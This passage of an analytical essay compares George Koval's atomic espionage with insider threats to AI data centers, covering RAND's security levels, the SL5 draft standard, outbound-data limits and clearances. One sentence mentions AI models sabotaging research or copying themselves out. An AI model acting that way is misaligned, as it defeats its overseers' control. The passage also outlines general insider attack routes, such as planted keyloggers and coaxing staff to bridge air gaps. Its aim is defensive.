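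Chen's sentence was about ten times as long as Ding's, although Chen was helping a Japanese supplier and Ding was building a company in China. The difference is partly due to the laws involved. Taiwan's National Security Act protects certain "national core key technologies", so the court could sentence Chen heavily for endangering them even though his motive was personal. After the espionage counts against Ding failed, Chhabria could sentence him only for stealing from Google.

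Chen obtained the material through people who still had access, much as Arthur Adams of the GRU did in the 1940s. Neither the Taiwanese case nor Ding's involved a trained agent taking the job himself, as Koval did.

The second case may involve a foreign state. On July 20, 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, with copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that they came across him while investigating an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military. *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com summary of agency reports, describes a plan by the former manager and a Hong Kong man, who has since died, to set up a company in China to analyze semiconductor materials. Prosecutors want a seven-year sentence. The number of defendants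 is unclear. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026), a Digitimes article, reports four, all former TSMC employees, while the other two articles describe one.

No court has yet tested these allegations, and none of the reports claims that the Chinese military placed the manager at TSMC. If prosecutors are right about the network, his case would be closer than Ding's to the espionage of the 1940s, but he would be more like the American scientists whom Soviet officers recruited than like Koval.

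Chip factories are the clearest exception to the argument that a rival can buy or observe what it needs. Nvidia's customers can buy a finished chip, but owning it doesn't teach them how TSMC made it. Los Alamos was in a similar position with Dayton's polonium. This production knowledge stays in the plant and with its workers, so someone who wants it has reason to look for a source inside.

According to the ChinaTechNews.com summary, TSMC found the copying through an internal investigation and recovered all 21 documents. But the company can't be certain that nobody read or copied them first, so recovering them doesn't settle the matter as recovering stolen polonium would.

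## Whether today's site security would stop a similar agent

George Koval's support job took him through buildings most of his fellow workers never entered. AI data centers also have support staff with access that wide. A trained agent with a believable history could probably still get such a job, and what he could then steal would depend mainly on how well the owner protects the machines. The strictest protections researchers have proposed are still mostly drafts and prototypes.

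### Who the support staff are

The closest counterparts to a health physicist are the people who maintain the power, cooling and fire protection, replace broken machines, and inspect the site for safety. They often work for contractors, so the company whose model runs on the machines may never have interviewed them.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates that a data center project planned for the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky, will create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. According to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data center, while NextEra Energy will build and own the gas plant and batteries that power it. Local utilities are also partners,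 and Brookfield was still talking to companies that might use the space. If each employer checks its own workers, an agent could get in through the employer that checks least carefully.

The department expects to finish cleaning up the old uranium plant in 2065, more than thirty years after the data center's planned completion in 2031. So health physicists from yet another employer will presumably work near the AI chips.

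Support staff can be a threat without a password, because their work can get them into the rooms where the computers are. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, lists maintenance and cleaning among the ways an attacker can get into a room legitimately. Attackers posing as overnight janitors once installed devices that record keystrokes at a bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer costs about $180. Koval could only carry information out, but a technician today could also leave a device that keeps collecting it after he goes home.

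Published rules give organizations a lot of discretion in how they vet people who need access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of a widely used catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue calls for screening people before giving them access, but each organization sets its own criteria and decides when to rescreen. Two data centers could both follow it while one interviews an electrician's former employers and the other runs a quick criminal check. The catalogue also includes an option to escort anyone who lacks the required authorization, which may matter more for contractors than screening.

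### RAND's five levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level describes the attackers a system can probably withstand. RAND based it on interviews with more than thirty experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights. One of those ways is "candidate placement", which is close to what the GRU did with Koval, although the GRU apparently didn't choose where he ended up. The table gives examples of what each level adds to the one before it.

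| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Buildings and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training | A cloud provider's ordinary data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training and drills | Guards; authorized people only; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | An insider-threat program; approval by several people for sensitive actions | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
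| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Encryption during processing; hardware limits on outbound data; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters | A completely isolated network; strict limits on who supplies hardware |

The number of independent layers of security also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

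SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 is, but the typical insider it is meant to stop is a disgruntled employee acting alone. Koval had a trained handler, money and a network in New York, so stopping someone like him probably takes SL4. If a capable state made the operation a top priority, stopping it would take SL5.

These levels are rough. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impossible. An agent's chance of getting access depends a good deal on that number.

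### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an enemy with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers mostly things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its insider threats include AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, but it leaves measures specific to them for later versions.

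The draft places the weights in enclaves, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. Inside an enclave, staff can run only code that has been tested and digitally signed. A larger research network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to the outside world. All of this equipment must be in "Red Zones", rooms built to the US intelligence agencies' standards for secret work. These rooms have interlocking doors that admit one authorized person at a time, shielding against stray radio signals, and no wireless devices.

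Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, which determine how thoroughly the company checks the person who holds it. Only people at the highest level can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs one of these people as an escort the whole time.

Keeping two authorized people in one hall around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. A site with ten such halls would need at least 84 employees, plus escorts for visitors. The escorts would also have to understand the work, because someone who can't tell a normal repair from a suspicious one can do little more than watch.

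The draft is least settled about the systems that today's counterparts to Koval look after. Its open questions include how to isolate power, cooling and fire protection that several Red Zones share. A cooling technician who never enters a Red Zone could still tell from the heat roughly how hard the machines inside are working. Another approach is to reduce the number of people who need to enter. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists human presence and the flow of materials among the considerations for designing a data center to withstand attacks by a state.

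MATS, an AI safety research program, published a profile of a Task Force researcher that describes a team building mock SL5 data centers with leading AI developers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further than RAND did two years earlier and argues that companies can build SL5 facilities today with proven technologies. The two judgments can be reconciled because the newer design is for purpose-built sites that only run finished models, and it lets data through some connections in one direction only. Training a model requires much more traffic between machines and more changes to the code, so it is probably harder to protect.

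### What the developers have disclosed

AI developers have published little that would let an outsider assign them a security level. In a May 2025 talk called *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force gave her own estimate because the information was "not publicly stated anywhere". She also said copies of weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Even SL2 allows weights only on servers, so a developer that allowed this would not meet it, even if its data center were well guarded.

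Companies have a good reason for not disclosing their security levels, since announcing a low one would help attackers choose targets. But without disclosure, a developer's customers and the government can't easily compare its security with a rival's.

Anthropic disclosed more about its security than most developers when it released Claude Opus 4 that month. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outbound data. But Anthropic's policy at the time excluded state programs that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider, so the protections were not designed to stop an agent like Koval. This was a deliberate choice about what that model needed, and it is little evidence of what Anthropic has done since.

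Senior security staff from the industry have at least taken part in the work on SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the security chief of Fluidstack, a data-center company. They add that being listed doesn't mean endorsing the whole document. It also doesn't commit anyone's employer to building anything.

### US policy and the Oak Ridge site

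The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST responded with a draft, SP 800-239, that analyzes threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary. The agenda of a workshop at NIST (2026) also listed talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A company that wanted to follow a standard today would have to choose among several unfinished ones, and NIST's guidance is usually voluntary for private companies.

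Existing standards are weak where support staff work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that physical security and the systems that control building equipment need strengthening against states. It also notes that stopping a suspicious computing job is expensive because the chips sit idle during the investigation. That expense could tempt a manager to accept an innocent explanation too quickly.

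Oak Ridge was a candidate for an AI data center. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* named it in July 2025 as one of four federal sites, along with Paducah, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and Idaho National Laboratory. The department then asked companies for proposals, and one official called the effort "Manhattan Project 2.0". Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that there were two parcels at Oak Ridge, and that the larger one included 83 acres where the K-25 uranium plant once stood.

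Nothing is being built there yet. On August 26, 2026, Pounds reported that the department had received proposals but was turning them down for now, to concentrate on Paducah and on Portsmouth, another former enrichment site, in Ohio. A spokesman said the department had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, which don't apply within the city.

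Savannah River, which once made plutonium and tritium for weapons, is further along. In July 2026 the government chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt data center. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* notes that any agreement still depends on safety and security reviews.

These projects are private, so building them on federal land doesn't guarantee federal security. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* described long-term leases that applicants alone would fund. Unless a lease sets its own rules, a technician at Paducah could face the same checks as one at any commercial site.

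### Which measures would have stopped Koval

The table applies seven common measures first to Koval and then to someone with a similar job at an AI data center. The judgments about Koval are inferences from what he is known to have done.

| Measure | Effect on Koval | Effect at an AI site |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Probably exposed, if anyone had contacted a supposed employer or a neighbor in Iowa | Catches an invented history; much weaker against a real one |
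| Continued re-checking | Possibly exposed at Dayton, but only by going beyond his own answers | Can reveal a secret second job or foreign contacts that began after hiring |
| Access by task | Confined only if the Army had divided his job among several people | Keeps most electricians and cooling staff away from the weights |
| Two-person rules | Little effect; a companion can't stop someone from remembering | Makes it hard to copy weights or plant a device alone |
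| Encryption during processing | No counterpart; he could measure the polonium directly | Stops a technician from reading weights off a cable or a removed part |
| Limits on outbound data | No effect; he could carry facts in his head | Can make stealing weights over a network take months |
| Hardware inspection | No effect; he isn't known to have planted anything | Can find altered chips and hidden devices |

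The measures that might have exposed Koval are checks on people. The last three measures are among the best protections for model weights, but they would have made no difference to him because he collected facts and didn't need to copy or alter anything. A site could protect its weights very well and still lose the kind of information he sent to Moscow.

A background investigation would be the best defense against Koval himself. The SL5 draft calls for everyone to complete a private version of the government's long security questionnaire, and adds interviews with the applicant and references at the top two levels. Relying on the questionnaire alone would repeat the Army's mistake of 1943, since the applicant supplies the answers. The interviews would have given Koval far more trouble. But he might never have faced them, because the draft assigns levels by access to the models and critical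 infrastructure, and a company could easily decide that a safety inspector needs only a low level.

Re-checks would have come late. The draft requires them every 13 months for the most sensitive jobs and every 18 months for the least sensitive. Koval arrived at Oak Ridge in August 1944, so on the 13-month schedule his first re-check would have been due in September 1945, after his description of the Oak Ridge plants but before his two dated reports on Dayton's polonium. On the 18-month schedule, it would have been due in February 1946, the month he left the Army.

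Re-checking would be more useful against someone like Linwei Ding, who began copying Google's files about three years after Google hired him. At the middle sensitivity level, the draft restricts second jobs and requires staff to report foreign contacts. The next level also requires notice of travel. Ding could have lied about all three, but he would have had to do so repeatedly.

### How far the technical limits go

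Limits on outbound data rely on the weights being large. A trillion-weight model is about two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The minimum time to copy the model is its size divided by the connection speed. The table compares this time with the time needed to copy a ten-megabyte technical document.

| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy the weights | Time to copy the document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | Under a tenth of a second |
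| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | Just under a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 80 seconds |

At the lowest speed, a thief would need to use the whole connection undisturbed for half a year. But the same limit would barely delay the theft of a document explaining how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Limiting the connection's speed would not prevent such leaks, which are close to how Koval worked.

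The limit also restricts honest users. A link of one megabit a second carries roughly 20,000 words of English each second. If each user receives 50 words a second, that serves about 400 people at once, which might suit a research team but not a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued over whether such limits could work without badly hurting legitimate use. The SL5 draft avoids some of the problem by focusing on models that a company uses internally.

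Anything larger than the limit has to leave the enclave on encrypted drives, which the company must then guard in transit, much as the Army guarded its plutonium convoys. But a stolen drive would be useless without the key, so the people who hold the keys are more attractive targets.

Confidential computing, which encrypts data during processing, is the measure most relevant to repair technicians. Ideally the weights would be readable only inside the chip, so that someone who opened the machine or tapped a cable would get nothing useful. Current products don't fully achieve this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. A technician who has time alone with a machine could carry out such an attack, so for now sites have to rely on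 the two-person rule to compensate.

Isolated networks have a similar weakness when something breaks. RAND describes how an attacker could disrupt an important service so that staff, rushing to fix it, connect a diagnostic device to a machine that should never be connected to the outside world. One expert told RAND that secret government networks had about 300 unintended connections a year. An agent on the repair staff wouldn't need to break in. He could suggest the connection himself, and his colleagues might welcome it as a way to get the system running again. RAND's SL5 benchmark would forbid the connection even during a serious failure, but a company losing money during an outage would find that rule hard to follow.

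### Should data-center staff hold government clearances?

The main argument for government clearances is that the government can see records a company can't. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it can ever be sufficient for SL5. Their private questionnaire relies on sources a company can lawfully consult, which normally exclude passport files and intelligence reports. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

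Koval's case supports this argument less than it first appears to. The State Department presumably had a file on his family's 1932 passport, which a company couldn't have consulted. But telephoning an employer he had invented could also have exposed him, and any company can do that. Government records would matter more against an agent who had really held the jobs he listed.

The most obvious objection is cost. Clearing all 8,000 construction workers at a site like Paducah would be a huge undertaking, and many would leave before the first chips arrived. A more practical plan would be to clear only the permanent staff who can reach the machines alone, and rely on escorts and inspections for everyone else. Someone could still hide a device in a wall during construction, but thoroughly inspecting the finished building seems a better answer to that risk than clearing every construction worker.

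Delay is a more serious objection, because AI companies are in a hurry, as General Groves was when he put speed first. If a clearance takes months, managers will want people to start before it arrives. The SL5 draft allows this with extra controls, but an agent might take advantage of the early start. Paducah is due to be completed in 2031, which leaves years to clear its first permanent staff. An existing site that has to replace a technician next week can't wait for a clearance, so it would need a reserve of people who already have one.

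Requiring clearances could also make it harder for companies to employ foreign-born talent, since clearances generally go only to US citizens. The usual answer is to clear only the few people who handle the machines and have researchers work elsewhere, but this might not exempt the researchers. The SL5 draft puts every access point to the research network, including those in remote offices, inside a Red Zone that only people at the highest sensitivity level may enter without an escort. If that level required a government clearance, many researchers would need one to work at their desks unescorted. The draft lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens as an unsolved problem.

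A citizenship rule would not have stopped Koval, who was born in Iowa. It would have kept out the German-born Klaus Fuchs, along with many of the émigré physicists who helped design the bomb. Such a rule seems a bad choice for an industry that depends on foreign researchers, unless it applies only to a few jobs.

Perhaps the most damaging objection to relying on clearances is that cleared people have spied. Koval had a top-secret clearance. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both spied for Moscow for years while holding high clearances, and Ames passed two polygraph tests while doing so. Defenders of clearances can fairly answer that Koval's check was cursory and that Ames and Hanssen turned to spying after they were hired. But the cases of Ames and Hanssen show that even a thorough check predicts little about what someone will do ten years later, which is a reason to limit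 what each person can reach, whoever did the vetting.

Clearances seem worthwhile for the few people who can be near unprotected weights or who hold the encryption keys. For most electricians and cooling technicians, a proper check of past employers and an escort near the machines would probably be better value. But companies can't make this choice entirely by themselves. A clearance normally requires a government sponsor and a need to see classified information, and a private company's model weights aren't classified. Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or a new law as possible solutions.
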